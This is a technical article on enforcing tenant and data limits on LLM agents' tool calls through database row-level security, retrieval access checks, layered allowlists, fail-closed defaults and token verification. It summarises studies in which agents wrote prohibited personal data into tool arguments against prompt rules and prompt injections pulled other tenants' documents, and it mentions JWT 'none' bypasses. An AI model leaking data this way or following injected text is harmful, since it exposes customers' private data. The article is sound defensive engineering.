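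Prompt rules also do not reliably control what a model writes into a permitted call. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to draft a product offer for an invented customer. The prompt gave the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and in most sessions a memo said, with varying insistence, that the offer had to include them. The experiment's policy prohibited including these details in all 120 sessions, but the prompt stated that restriction in only 90. Agents put prohibited data into the arguments in 40 of those 90 sessions.

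The rate fell as the rule became stricter:

| Rule in the prompt | Sessions with prohibited data |
|---|---|
| none | 66.7% |
| use as little personal data as possible | 60.0% |
| do not send these four fields | 46.7% |
| do not send them for this purpose, whatever a memo says | 26.7% |

Under the strictest rule, two DeepSeek models went from disclosing data in every session to none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed it in four of six sessions, the same as with no rule. Each model had only six sessions at each rule level, so one session changes its disclosure rate by almost 17 percentage points. The researchers recorded the proposed calls without sending them, so code between the model and the tool could still have blocked them all.

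*The Claws in Plain Sight* also exposes a gap in `check_export`. If the export tool had a free-text `message` argument, a call could pass the region and domain tests and still carry another customer's details in the message. A filter that keeps those details from the model also prevents this leak.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a framework for enforcing policies on generative AI, calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts and recommends them only as guidance where a hard mechanism exists. These prompts remain common in products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in production systems and found that five rely on the model to obey written rules.

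### Filtering rows below the tool

Once the tenant is no longer a tool argument, other code has to add it to every query. If each tool has its own tenant filter, a service with 30 tools and 20 tables has up to 600 places where a developer can forget one. A query missing the filter returns other tenants' rows without an error, so the developer may not notice for a long time.

The stronger of two remedies puts the filter in the database. In PostgreSQL and SQL Server the feature is row-level security, which attaches a condition to a table and applies it to every query on that table. A PostgreSQL policy for the reports table could look like this:

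```sql
ALTER TABLE reports ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_tenant ON reports
    USING (tenant = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

When an Alder user starts a request, the application sets `app.tenant` to `alder` on the database connection. If a tool then runs `SELECT * FROM reports`, the table's row-level security policy limits the results to Alder's reports. PostgreSQL exempts the table's owner from the policy by default and always exempts superusers, so the application has to connect with an account that is neither. That account can change `app.tenant`, so the application should not offer the agent a free-form SQL tool that uses it. SQL Server can make the equivalent value read-only for the life of the connection.

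Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes the same mechanism for Oracle's MCP server. The server puts the caller's identity into the database session, where SQL code can use it to filter rows. For resources outside a database, such as files, AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* describes an MCP server that uses the tenant's identity to get temporary credentials that work only for that tenant's resources.

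The hotel system uses MySQL, which has no row-level security, so Baig and colleagues built a substitute from views. The application's account can read the views but none of the underlying tables, and each view joins its table to the caller's scope. A query that names a table directly fails with a permission error.

The weaker remedy needs no change to the database. All queries go through one module in the application, a query builder that a developer can't create without an entitlement and that always adds the tenant filter. The function that executes queries accepts only the builder's objects, so a developer who passes it ordinary SQL text gets a type error. The two approaches compare as follows:

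| | Views or row-level security | Guarded query builder |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the filter | database | one application module |
| Change to the database | a view or policy for each table | none |
| A developer forgets the filter | the database applies it anyway | the query fails with an error |
| Code connects without the module | the database still restricts it | the code can read every tenant |
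| Median time for a 20-hotel scope | 1.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

Fandaqah runs the query builder in production because the views require a change to its main database, and that change needs approval. Its researchers tested the views on a local copy. They also checked the deployed code and found that every tool with database access used the builder, but that check has to be repeated whenever somebody adds a tool.

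*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes side channels, such as query timing, that let a tenant learn about rows that a row filter removes.

#### Joins

A filter on one table does not restrict the tables that a query joins to it. Suppose a tool lists the Harbour's reservations with each guest's name:

```sql
SELECT r.date_from, c.name, c.phone
FROM reservations r
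LEFT JOIN customer c ON c.id = r.customer_id
WHERE r.hotel_id = 'harbour';
```

Every reservation belongs to the Harbour, but the customer records may not. In the hotel system, a returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a record that another hotel created. In the relationship with the highest rate, 15.72% of rows pointed to another tenant's record, and every such record the researchers inspected held a name and a telephone number. They calculated the rate from summary queries and did not run the leaking join on the live data.

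About two fifths of the audited relationships crossed a tenant boundary at least once. Another relationship from the same source table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a developer can't guess the risk from the table names. A test with a few sample bookings would probably miss such rare crossings.

Their builder therefore requires developers to declare joins and adds a condition that both rows belong to the same tenant. It also records the joined table in the log. Before this change, the log recorded only the first table, so an unfiltered join to `customer` did not appear in it. Because of the tenant condition, a left join returns a booking without the guest's name if the guest record belongs to another hotel, so the operator may have to give each hotel its own copy of the record. Row-level security has the same effect if both tables have a policy.

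Rows without a tenant are also a problem. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant value, so the filter hid them from everybody. This leaks nothing, but an agent asked for a total would report a number that is too low, with no sign that anything was missing.

### What the database filter costs

When a caller has one tenant, the filter is a simple equality, and the database can use an index (a sorted structure like the index of a book) to find the rows quickly. When the caller has several, the filter has to test whether each row's tenant is in a set. Because the set comes from the session, a natural way to write this in MySQL is to store the set as JSON text and test each row with a function:

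```sql
WHERE JSON_CONTAINS(@scope, CAST(hotel_id AS JSON))
```

The database can't look up the result of that function in its index, so it goes through the whole index. The alternative turns the set into a small temporary table and joins it to the data:

```sql
JOIN JSON_TABLE(@scope, '$[*]' COLUMNS (id INT PATH '$')) AS s
  ON s.id = hotel_id
```

With the join, the database can do one index lookup for each hotel in the set. For a scope of three hotels, the median time was 5,781 milliseconds with the function and 101 with the join, and the results were identical. A query with the hotels listed directly in it took 81 milliseconds, but the application would then have to assemble the filter for each query, which the design is meant to avoid. The join helps only where the tenant column is indexed, and about a fifth of the tables that the tools could reach had no such index.

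The production query builder can't use this join. Its time rose gradually from 339 milliseconds for two hotels to 1,065 for ten, then jumped to 10,005 for 15. At that size, MySQL's planner switched from the tenant index to one on the column that marks deleted rows. The view version took 1,549 milliseconds for 20 hotels. Baig and colleagues think an index combining the two columns would remove the jump, but they couldn't test this on their read-only copy of the database.

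The more tenants a caller is entitled to access, the slower their queries and the more they have to lose from an injection. An operator who tests only with single-tenant accounts will not see either problem.

All of these figures come from one company's database, and three of the paper's four authors work there. The company does not disclose the number of tables, rows or hotels. Other users were working on the database during the measurements, and an early test ranked two query forms in the wrong order, which the researchers corrected by alternating them. The 15.72% and the threshold near 15 hotels are therefore not estimates for other systems. Their causes, unfiltered joins and functions that prevent the use of an index, will occur in any database with a similar design.

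### The same problem in document search

Agents often search documents as well as query tables. The usual system splits documents into passages and returns those closest in meaning to the question. The ranking does not depend on who may read a passage. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) measured how often this exposes another tenant's documents.

The experiment had three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and overlapping topics. It tested 300 queries in which a user of one tenant asked about another's documents, and 90 prompt injections. These ran in four configurations, with or without an access check on the search and with the agent's loop running on either the client or the server.

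| Access check | Agent's loop | Injections that exposed another tenant's data |
|---|---|---|
| none | client | 72 of 90 (80.0%) |
| none | server | 56 of 90 (62.2%) |
| yes | client | 0 of 90 |
| yes | server | 0 of 90 |

Without the check, 98% to 100% of ordinary cross-tenant queries also returned another tenant's passages, compared with none when it was on. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly for contacting the login service, while the model took several seconds to answer.

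The baseline in the hotel experiment correctly checked the tenant argument, while Arceo and Narsing's baseline had no access check. Their leak rate near 100% is therefore expected, since nothing stopped the search when a finance user asked for engineering documents. Each of their users also belonged to a single tenant, so the study does not test the case of the manager with three hotels. But it shows that injections had no effect once the search had removed other tenants' passages, because the model never received them.

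The check worked equally well on the client in these tests, but there it works only if the client calls the checked version of the search. A modified client can't skip the check on the server. The server version took about three seconds longer per request.

Filtering by tenant after the search can make the answers worse. The search engine finds the closest passages among all tenants, and few may remain once the code discards the forbidden ones. To return five passages, the test system fetched 25 and filtered them. With 100 passages in the collection, it found all the right ones. With 50,000, it leaked no data but found only 0.2% of them, because other tenants' passages filled the 25 places. Search engines that apply the tenant filter during the search avoid this problem. The paper recommends several, including pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus.

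*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting such systems, also concludes that late access checks are riskier than early ones. Its evidence includes the study by Arceo and Narsing. In another study it covers, a filter based on a language model scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. So there is little reason to ask a model which documents a user may read when the application already has the answer.

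### Which arguments can leave the schema

An argument can leave the schema when the caller's identity determines its value. In the notation for the validator, P(c, t, i) then has exactly one member, so the model has no choice to make and the application can fill in the value. The tenant and the user's ID meet this condition in almost every tool. For the export service, the arguments divide like this:

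| Value | What determines it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| tenant | the login, or the user's choice in a menu | the application supplies it |
| user ID | the login | the application supplies it |
| `report_id` | the user's request | stays, and the database searches only the tenant's reports |
| `region` | the user's request, within the tenant's limits | stays, and the validator checks it |
| `destination_url` | the user's request, within the tenant's limits | stays, and the validator checks it |

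The region and the destination have to stay as arguments because Alder's users may choose between Ireland and Frankfurt, and Birch's users may choose any address. If the application picked these values, the agent could not do what the user asked. These arguments still need the list comparisons in `check_export`.

If report IDs are unique across the service, a `report_id` of `r-2209` identifies Alder just as a `tenant_id` would. The tool has to look up the report through the filtered connection. With the row-level security policy above, a Birch user who asks for `r-2209` gets no row. The tool should answer "not found" both for another tenant's report and for an ID that doesn't exist, because separate messages would let an attacker find out which IDs are in use.

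Access limits within a tenant need the same treatment. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service in which each tenant's agents belonged to separate groups with their own records. When an agent fetched a record by its ID, the server checked the tenant but not the group, and all 164 probes for another group's records succeeded. The provider fixed the server the next day. If Alder wanted to keep its salary reports within one department, filtering by tenant alone would still let its other departments read them.

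A destination can also stay in the schema and become easier to check. Alder could register its addresses under short names, such as `inbox` and `archive`. The tool would then take a `destination` argument with two possible values, and the application would translate the name into the address. The model would never write a web address for Alder, so these calls would avoid the parsing problems. Birch needs to send reports to unregistered addresses, so its version of the tool has to keep `destination_url`.

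## Combining limits, and what to do when one is missing

The checks so far compare a call with one record per tenant, but a working service usually has limits from several parties. The operator may run storage in only four regions, Alder's contract may allow two of them, an Alder administrator may confine a contractor to one, and a user may pick a region from a menu for a single run. These limits belong to the platform, tenant, user and request layers, respectively.

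A value passes if every layer's allowlist contains it and no layer's blocklist does. With A for an allowlist and B for a blocklist, the effective limit is

```
E = (A_platform ∩ A_tenant ∩ A_user ∩ A_request)
    − (B_platform ∪ B_tenant ∪ B_user ∪ B_request)
```

The symbol ∩ means the values that two sets share, ∪ means the values in either set, and the minus sign means the values in the first set that are not in the second. E replaces P(c, t, i) in the validator's rule.

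Suppose the platform has storage in `eu-west-1`, `eu-central-1`, `eu-north-1` and `us-east-1`, and the operator has blocked `eu-west-1` for a week because of a fault there. An Alder analyst has no personal limits. An Alder contractor has a personal list of `eu-west-1` and `us-east-1`. A Birch user has chosen "Europe only" in a menu.

| After applying | Alder analyst | Alder contractor | Birch user |
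|---|---|---|---|
| platform allowlist | all four | all four | all four |
| tenant allowlist | `eu-west-1`, `eu-central-1` | `eu-west-1`, `eu-central-1` | all four |
| user allowlist | `eu-west-1`, `eu-central-1` | `eu-west-1` | all four |
| request allowlist | `eu-west-1`, `eu-central-1` | `eu-west-1` | the three European regions |
| platform blocklist | `eu-central-1` | none | `eu-central-1`, `eu-north-1` |

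The Alder administrator gave the contractor `us-east-1`, which Alder's contract does not allow, so the intersection dropped that region. By the end of the week, the contractor has no region left to export to, even though every layer allows at least one. The log should show which layer removed the last region, because otherwise support staff will probably look for a mistake in the contractor's record.

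Each step can only remove values, so the operator can let Alder's administrators edit their own users' limits without checking every edit against the contract. Even if the model wrote the request layer, the worst result would be a refusal. However, a lower layer can't grant an exception. If Alder wants one analyst to export to the United States for a single project, the operator has to add `us-east-1` to Alder's record and then give every other Alder user a narrower list.

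For domains, code should test the address against each layer's list instead of intersecting the lists as text. If an entry covers its subdomains, `example.com` in one layer and `docs.example.com` in another both permit `docs.example.com`, but a text intersection would omit it because the strings differ.

### Narrowing and widening in Anthropic's products

In September 2025, an administrator could set a domain list for Claude's web search tool across the whole organisation, and a developer could add `allowed_domains` to a single request. Anthropic specified that the request's domains could only narrow the organisation's list, and that the API would return a validation error if the two conflicted. If the organisation's list were `example.com`, a request that allowed `docs.example.com` would presumably pass, because entries cover subdomains, and one that allowed `collector.example` would fail.

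An error is better than quietly dropping the extra domain, which would leave the developer with sparse search results and no explanation. Anthropic's current page on the tool no longer includes this rule, and for the company's hosted agents it refers readers to a separate page on organisation settings. An operator who relies on the rule should test it by requesting a domain outside the organisation's list.

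In the reporting service, the organisation's list would be the platform layer, and the application would copy each tenant's domains into the request. But `allowed_domains` is optional, so if the application finds no record for Cobalt and omits it, Cobalt's agent can search every site the organisation allows.

Claude Code combines some of its lists in the opposite way. An administrator can restrict which MCP servers it loads with the `allowedMcpServers` setting. By default, Claude Code joins the allowlists from every settings file, including the user's own, so Anthropic warns that a user can broaden what the administrator permits. Claude Code also joins the blocklists, which matches the formula, since a longer blocklist can only remove more servers.

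The setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` makes Claude Code ignore users' allowlists, so an administrator needs to set an allowlist too. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads every server that passes the blocklist.

### What a missing layer does

Most Alder users have no personal limits, so the user layer is usually missing. Code can read a missing allowlist in two ways, and the results are as far apart as they can be:

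```
X ∩ everything = X
X ∩ nothing    = nothing
```

If code treats a missing layer as allowing everything, the layer has no effect, and if it treats the layer as allowing nothing, it refuses every call. Allowing nothing when the user layer is missing would stop all of Alder's ordinary employees from exporting. Allowing everything when the tenant layer is missing would let Cobalt export to any region on the platform.

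The developer therefore has to declare which layers are required. In the export service, the platform and tenant layers are required, and the user and request layers are optional. Even for an optional layer, the service needs to distinguish a user who has no limits from a failed lookup of that user's limits. If the contractor's record disappears, the contractor gets access to both of Alder's regions instead of one. The tenant layer still prevents access beyond those regions, but an Alder administrator who needs contractor limits to hold should require a record for every user.

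A common piece of Python gets this wrong:

```python
layers = [s for s in (platform, tenant, user, request) if s is not None]
allowed = all(region in s for s in layers)
```

The first line drops missing layers, so Cobalt keeps the platform's four regions. If every layer is missing, `layers` is empty and Python's `all` returns `True`, because nothing in an empty list fails the test.

### What an empty list means

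Two coding agents have settings with almost identical names that treat an empty list in opposite ways. In Claude Code, leaving out `allowedMcpServers` allows every server, and an empty list allows none except the organisation's own. In Cline, `allowedMCPServers` restricts servers on the user's machine only if it has at least one entry, so an empty list has the same effect as leaving the setting out.

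Removing servers from Cline's approved list tightens the restriction, but emptying the list lifts it completely. Cline has a separate switch for blocking all local servers.

*ADR 0004* (2026), a design record for a program that runs several agents in one process, makes the same choice as Cline. To keep agents from seeing each other's tools, the program removes every tool that isn't on an agent's `allowed_tools` list, but an empty list leaves every registered tool visible. One agent answers sales leads on WhatsApp, and another has credentials for servers. Somebody who cleared the sales agent's list to disable it would give it every registered tool.

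Adding the built-in toolset to one of Anthropic's hosted agents turns on all eight tools, including a shell. Anthropic's *Tools* documents a `default_config` switch that starts with everything off. Stating the default explicitly makes it clear what a missing entry means.

Developers don't always choose these meanings deliberately. In Python, `if regions:` treats `None` and an empty list alike. A YAML file with `regions:` and nothing after the colon produces `null`. Many Go programs mark JSON fields with `omitempty`, which leaves an empty list out of the output, so a record that meant "allow nothing" comes out with the field missing.

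### Eight states of a tenant's limit

The table gives a recommended result for `export_report` in each state.

| State | Example | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown tenant | the login token names `aldr`, which is not a customer | refuse, end the run and alert the operator | the fault is in the login, so no record can be the right one |
| Known tenant, no record | Cobalt | refuse and alert | either nobody has decided or a fault deleted the decision |
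| Missing field | a record with `domains` but no `regions` | refuse and alert | the record may be older than the field |
| `null` | `regions: null` | refuse and alert | programs disagree about what `null` means |
| Empty list | `regions: []` | refuse, no alert | somebody decided to allow nothing |
| Explicit "unrestricted" | Birch | permit whatever the other layers permit | somebody decided to set no limit |
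| Malformed record | `domains: "alder.example"`, text instead of a list | refuse and alert | code can misread it |
| Store unreachable | the database does not answer | use a recent copy if there is one, otherwise refuse and ask the user to try later | a limit may exist, but the service can't read it |

A missing field, `null` and an empty list all lead to a refusal, so a program that turns one into another can cause a false alert but not a leak. Lost data also can't produce the word "unrestricted".

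The malformed record can let the wrong hosts through. If `domains` is the string `alder.example`, then `name in domains` in Python does a substring check, so the host `der.example` passes, and anybody could register it. Claude Code handles a similar case on Windows by treating an administrator's policy as present even when it can't read it. Otherwise, settings that the user can edit would take effect in place of a damaged policy.

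The table changes nothing for Alder while its record is intact. If an edit deletes the record's `regions` field, Alder's exports stop even though its domain list is still good. Birch can export to all four platform regions, but the operator's block on private network addresses still applies. Cobalt's exports are refused because its record is missing, and the alert prompts somebody to find out why. If somebody deletes Birch's record by mistake, the same thing happens to Birch, although it never had a limit.

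If code treats a missing blocklist as empty, it blocks nothing, so the check fails open. The record should be required to include a blocklist, with `[]` when there is nothing to block.

Most of the table can go into the type of the record:

```python
from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel, ConfigDict

class TenantPolicy(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")
    regions: frozenset[str] | Literal["unrestricted"]
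    domains: frozenset[str] | Literal["unrestricted"]
    blocked_regions: frozenset[str]
```

Pydantic requires every field that has no default, so a record without `regions` fails to load. A record also fails if `regions` is `null` or any text other than "unrestricted". The `extra` setting rejects unknown field names; without it, a misspelled optional field would be ignored without an error. Because regions and domains have separate values, a tenant can have free choice of region and a fixed list of recipients. The single `unrestricted` flag in the earlier `PolicyContext` can't represent that combination.

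When Cobalt's record is missing, `load_policy` can return a policy context that permits nothing and log the reason. The `narrow_regions` function then leaves out `export_report`, and the other tools keep working. Raising an error would end the run, and Cobalt's users could not even ask for a summary. *ADR 0004* notes that when tools are hidden, the agent replies that it can't do something and nobody knows why. A sentence in Cobalt's system prompt, such as "exports are not set up for this account; contact support", would prevent that.

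### Conflicting defaults in published samples

Google's sample database tool has a policy with two fields, `tables` and `select_only`. The code is a conceptual example, not evidence of how any product behaves. The table follows the code as published.

| What is missing | Python and TypeScript | Go |
|---|---|---|
| the whole policy | refuses every table | returns an error |
| `tables` | refuses every table | skips the table check |
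| `select_only` | accepts any kind of statement | accepts any kind of statement |

In the Python version, a missing `tables` field defaults to an empty list, which fails closed, but a missing `select_only` field defaults to `False`, which fails open. If a developer misspells `select_only`, the tool accepts `DELETE FROM mytable1`, because `mytable1` is a permitted table. Replacing the field with `allow_writes` would fix this, since `False` would then be the safe default.

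In Go, the code could skip the table check even when the policy is complete and correct. It expects `tables` to be a `[]string`, but Go's JSON decoder produces `[]any` when it isn't given a type. `tables` may therefore have the wrong type after an application saves the policy as JSON and reads it back. If the whole policy has the wrong type, the code skips both checks.

Google's sample callback, which compares the user ID in the arguments with the one in the session, has a similar gap. In Python, if the session has no user ID and the model leaves out the user ID argument, both values are `None`, so the comparison succeeds and the call goes ahead. The Go version blocks the call because it first checks whether the session value is missing.

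In the AWS insurance sample that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, a user with no recorded location is labelled "UNKNOWN", so the forbid rules for "EU" and "RESTRICTED" users don't apply. The article's results list adjuster002 as an EU user whose request for claim details the gateway should refuse, but adjuster002 is missing from the four-user lookup table printed in the article. With that table, the gateway would allow the request, although the row and column filters in the data store would still apply. The full sample may contain a longer table.

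Changing one word would close the gap. If the lookup returned "RESTRICTED" for users it can't find, the existing rule would deny them all five tools.

### How a forbid rule can vanish in Cedar

Cedar denies by default and lets a forbid rule override any permit, but it ignores any rule that raises an error. Cedar's documentation calls this "skip on error".

Skipping a permit rule takes access away, and skipping a forbid rule can grant it. Suppose the operator lets everyone export and then forbids regions outside the caller's list:

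```
permit(principal, action == Action::"export_report", resource);

forbid(principal, action == Action::"export_report", resource)
unless { context.allowed_regions.contains(context.region) };
```

For Alder, a call with `us-east-1` makes the forbid rule true, so Cedar denies the call. For Cobalt, `allowed_regions` doesn't exist, so the forbid rule raises an error and Cedar skips it. The permit rule still applies, so Cobalt can export to any region.

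One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) demonstrates this with an administrative server that users may reach only from a particular network. The application set `viaAdminNetwork` to true for calls from that network and omitted the key for all others, so the rule failed on exactly the calls it was meant to stop.

Cedar's `has` operator tests whether a value exists, which avoids the error. It doesn't settle which way the rule fails:

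| Rule | If `allowed_regions` is missing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| permit when the list contains the region | error, and Cedar skips the permit | deny |
| broad permit, and forbid unless the list contains the region | error, and Cedar skips the forbid | allow |
| broad permit, and forbid unless the list exists and contains the region | the forbid applies | deny |
| broad permit, and forbid when the list exists and lacks the region | the forbid does not apply | allow |

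AWS's rule for EU users has the same form as the last row, with the location in place of the list. If there is no broader permit, the permit rule in the first row denies Cobalt even though the rule's author never thought about missing data. This is the best reason to write limits as permit rules.

#### Why Cedar skips errors

Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever any rule raised an error, but objected that an application could work well with 100 rules and then refuse every request because of a mistake in the 101st. Cedar instead skips the broken rule and includes its identifier in the response, so an application can still turn an allow into a deny.

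The objection is strongest for rules that apply to every action. Cedar checks a rule's principal, action and resource before its conditions, and that first step can't raise an error. So even if errors led to denial, a broken rule about `export_report` would affect only exports.

Cerbos (2026), another policy engine, now offers that middle course. Until this year it treated an error in a deny rule as false, much as Cedar does. In July, Cerbos announced that the next version would treat such an error as true, and it began logging warnings to help customers find the affected rules first. The August version added a strict mode, in which an error denies only the action whose rule raised it. The release notes list the mode as an enhancement with its own setting, so an operator should check whether it is on. *xds/rbac*, a change to the access-control engine in gRPC (a library for calls between services),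 likewise makes the result of an error depend on whether the rule allows or denies.

Cedar's validator can find the mistake earlier by comparing rules with a schema of the expected data. According to Cedar's documentation, it catches any optional value that a rule reads without a `has` test. Rules that pass raise no errors on data that fits the schema. The application has to send data that fits, which is easiest if it always includes the key, with `false` or an empty list when there is nothing to report. A validator can't catch the rule in the last row of the table, because that rule raises no error.

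### Missing keys in AWS IAM

IAM evaluates conditions on context keys, which are facts about a request such as the caller's tags or the source address. When a key is absent, AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* specifies that an ordinary comparison is false and a negated one is true. Whether that opens or closes access depends on the statement:

| Statement | Absent key | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow if the tag equals a value | false | grants nothing |
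| Allow if the tag does not equal a value | true | grants access |
| Deny if the tag equals a value | false | does not deny |
| Deny if the tag does not equal a value | true | denies |

An operator who wants to keep Alder from writing to a shared storage area might add a statement that allows writes if the caller's `tenant` tag is not `alder`. The nightly job has no `tenant` tag, so the condition is true and the job can write there, even when it is working on Alder's reports.

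The operator `ForAllValues` is easier to misread. It tests whether every value in the request is on the policy's list, and it returns true if the request has no values, for the same reason that Python's `all` does. AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* warns that using it in an Allow statement can grant too much. The remedy is a second condition that requires the key to exist:

```json
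"Condition": {
  "ForAllValues:StringEquals": { "aws:TagKeys": ["tenant", "environment"] },
  "Null": { "aws:TagKeys": "false" }
}
```

`Null` with the value `"false"` means that the key must not be absent. Without that line, a request with no tags would pass.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about how `ForAllValues` treats an absent key. The general rule is that it evaluates to true, and a worked table for resource names is consistent with this, but a worked table for `ForAllValues:StringNotLike` shows "No match". The example in that second table is a Deny statement that blocks access to storage outside certain parts of the organisation, so whether it blocks a request without the key depends on which version is correct. Anyone copying the example should test that case.

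Sometimes a missing key is normal, and refusing the request would be a mistake. Launching a server on AWS also involves disk images and login keys, which have no server type. A statement that allows only small server types therefore blocks every launch, because its condition is false for those resources. Adding `IfExists` to the operator applies the test only where the key exists. Like an optional layer, this is safe because the rule's author has stated in the rule that absence is expected.

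### Arguments for refusing and for permitting

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic case for refusing by default in their 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems, where they called the principle "fail-safe defaults". They recommended that systems forbid everything that isn't explicitly permitted. Their main reason was that a mistake in a system that lists what is permitted usually blocks something legitimate, so the user complains, while a mistake in one that lists what is forbidden usually allows something it shouldn't, and nobody has cause to report it.

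If a migration deleted Cobalt's record and the check fails closed, Cobalt's users will probably call support the same day. If the check fails open, the exports succeed and the missing record may be noticed only in an audit. The harm from failing open is also harder to undo, because the service can rerun a refused export but can't recall a report from somebody else's server.

The arguments against failing closed are mostly about scale. A policy store outage affects every tenant at once, including Birch, which has no limits to enforce. Suppose the operator adds the check to a service with 500 customers, of whom 460 have no record because nobody needed one before. Failing closed would stop exports for all 460 on the first morning. Staff would then face pressure to mark everyone as unrestricted, which would remove the protection and leave records that look like deliberate decisions.

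A new customer whose first export fails may also conclude that the product doesn't work. Refusal can itself cause harm. One Cloud Please describes a rule that lets staff log in from the primary site, or from anywhere with an emergency account, but the name of the emergency attribute is mistyped. Cedar stops reading the condition once the primary-site test is true, so the rule works for months and fails only when the site is down and someone needs the emergency account.

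Claude Code fetches an organisation's settings from Anthropic's servers when it starts. According to Anthropic, if the fetch fails, it normally continues with the copy from the last successful fetch. On a machine that has never fetched any, it continues with only the settings that an administrator has placed on the device. An administrator who would rather block use than run without fresh settings can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which makes Claude Code exit if the fetch fails. Anthropic warns that, with this option set, nobody can start the program while its server is unreachable. Login commands still work, so users can repair an expired login.

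By default, Claude Code applies most cached settings immediately. It waits for the server to confirm cached network proxies and login credentials before using them, because a tampered copy could redirect the request that checks it.

The export service can make the same distinction between tools. When the policy store is down, a tool that summarises a tenant's own reports can continue, since the database still filters the rows. `export_report` should stop once the cached copy is too old to trust. An outage then blocks some of Birch's exports, which the application can queue and send later if the limits permit them.

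### Introducing the check to existing customers

The 460 customers without records are a reason to introduce the check gradually, and they don't justify a permanent default of "allow". A workable order is:

1. Write a record for every tenant whose contract contains a limit.
2. Run the check in log-only mode.
3. Enforce the limits for tenants that have a record, and require a record for all new tenants.
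4. Contact the rest, and record each answer as a list or as "unrestricted", with the name of the person who decided and the date.
5. After an announced date, refuse exports for any tenant that still has no record.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's article recommends starting AWS's gateway in log-only mode. The log needs to record the reason for each decision as well as the decision, because "would refuse, no record" means the customer needs a letter, while "would refuse, region not on list" may mean a violation is already happening.

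If the missing records are filled in from the log of destinations that a tenant used last month, a person at the tenant should confirm each entry. Approving every destination would put the attacker's address on the tenant's list if the shopper's comment had already caused one export to `collector.example`.

Log-only mode is a way of failing open, and nothing in the product's behaviour shows that it is still on. An end date in the configuration, after which the check enforces its decisions, prevents a trial from lasting for years. The operator should also be able to set the mode for one tenant at a time, so that a mistake in Birch's record doesn't force the operator to switch off enforcement for Alder too.

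For new customers, the sign-up form can ask where reports may go. If the limits are NOT NULL columns in the tenant table, nobody can create a tenant without them. After the fifth step, a missing limit is then always a fault, and the alert is serious enough to wake someone.

The same idea works for the platform layer, which belongs in the application's configuration. If the list of platform regions is missing, the application should refuse to start. That failure happens during a deployment, when an engineer is watching and the old version is still serving customers. The start-up test should cover only the configuration, not the policy store, because otherwise any server that restarted during a brief database outage would fail to start.

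Each of the eight states then needs a test at every place that enforces the limit. If a validator refuses Cobalt but a gateway permits it, the mismatch will go unnoticed until the nightly job, which goes through only one of them, runs for a tenant with no record.

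## Keeping the policy data trustworthy

A missing limit can trigger an alert, but a limit that is present and wrong looks normal, and the validator enforces it.

Suppose an Alder administrator adds `alder.example` to the company's approved domains. The entry passes through several places before it reaches `check_export`, and different people and programs can change it at each one.

| Place | Who or what can change the entry |
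|---|---|
| settings screen | Alder's administrators, the operator's support staff, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts |
| policy table in the database | every program whose account can write to the table, including migration scripts |
| copy in a login token or a cache | the login service, or the code that fills the cache |
| policy context in the running application | other code in the same process, which can include the agent's tools |
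| the domain itself | whoever registers it next, if Alder lets it lapse |

### Four ways to carry a limit to the check

Designs differ most in how the entry gets from the database to the validator.

| Carrier | Who can alter it on the way | How old it can be | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| claims in a signed login token | nobody without the login service's private key | the token's lifetime | the user's ID and tenant |
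| lookup on the server, keyed by the verified tenant | anyone who can write to the policy table or its cache | the cache's lifetime | the limits themselves |
| session state | tools, callbacks and application code | the length of the session, which may be weeks | hints for the model |
| request headers | anyone who can send a request | as new as the request | delivering the signed token |

Putting all of a caller's limits into the token saves a database query, and the token rarely becomes too large. In the hotel system that Baig and colleagues studied, a list of 200 tenants took 693 bytes and a list of 1,000 took 3.9 kilobytes, against a working limit of 7 kilobytes. The stronger objections are that the limits can go out of date and that the token can expose private information. A signed token is usually not encrypted, so every Alder employee could read the list of approved domains in their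 own token, including the domain of the law firm that specialises in mergers.

For the export service, the best combination is a token that proves the user's identity and tenant, and a lookup of the limits under that tenant. In a Cedar request, these facts belong on the principal. Cedar's *Don’t use the context field to hold information about the principal* reserves the context record for facts about the request, such as the time of day or the state of the caller's device. AgentCore's tags follow this advice, but its interceptors have to write looked-up values next to the model's arguments.

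### What to verify in a token

Most login tokens are JSON Web Tokens. This function checks one with PyJWT, a Python library:

```python
import jwt

def verified_caller(token: str, key) -> tuple[str, str]:
    claims = jwt.decode(
        token,
        key,
        algorithms=["RS256"],
        issuer="https://login.reports.example",
        audience="export-service",
        options={"require": ["exp", "iss", "aud", "sub", "tenant"]},
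    )
    return claims["sub"], claims["tenant"]
```

Each setting stops a different kind of bad token:

| Check | Example of a token it refuses |
|---|---|
| signature | a Cobalt user's token after the user has changed `tenant` to `birch` |
| algorithm | a token whose header claims that it needs no signature |
| issuer | a token from the operator's test environment, where anybody can create a tenant called `birch` |
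| audience | a token that the same login service issued for a calendar application |
| expiry | a token that somebody copied from last month's log |

PyJWT skips the issuer check if the developer leaves out `issuer`, so a version of this function without that argument would still pass every ordinary test.

The signing algorithm needs its own check because the token's header names it, and some libraries have trusted that name. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft that would replace the current internet standard, reports that attackers could change the name to "none" and these libraries would accept the token without a signature. Some developers blocked "none", but their code still accepted "noNE" because the block was case-sensitive and the code that later read the name was not. The draft therefore recommends an allowlist of algorithms. It also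 warns that claims can carry attacks, for instance when a server puts a claim into a database query or fetches a URL from one.

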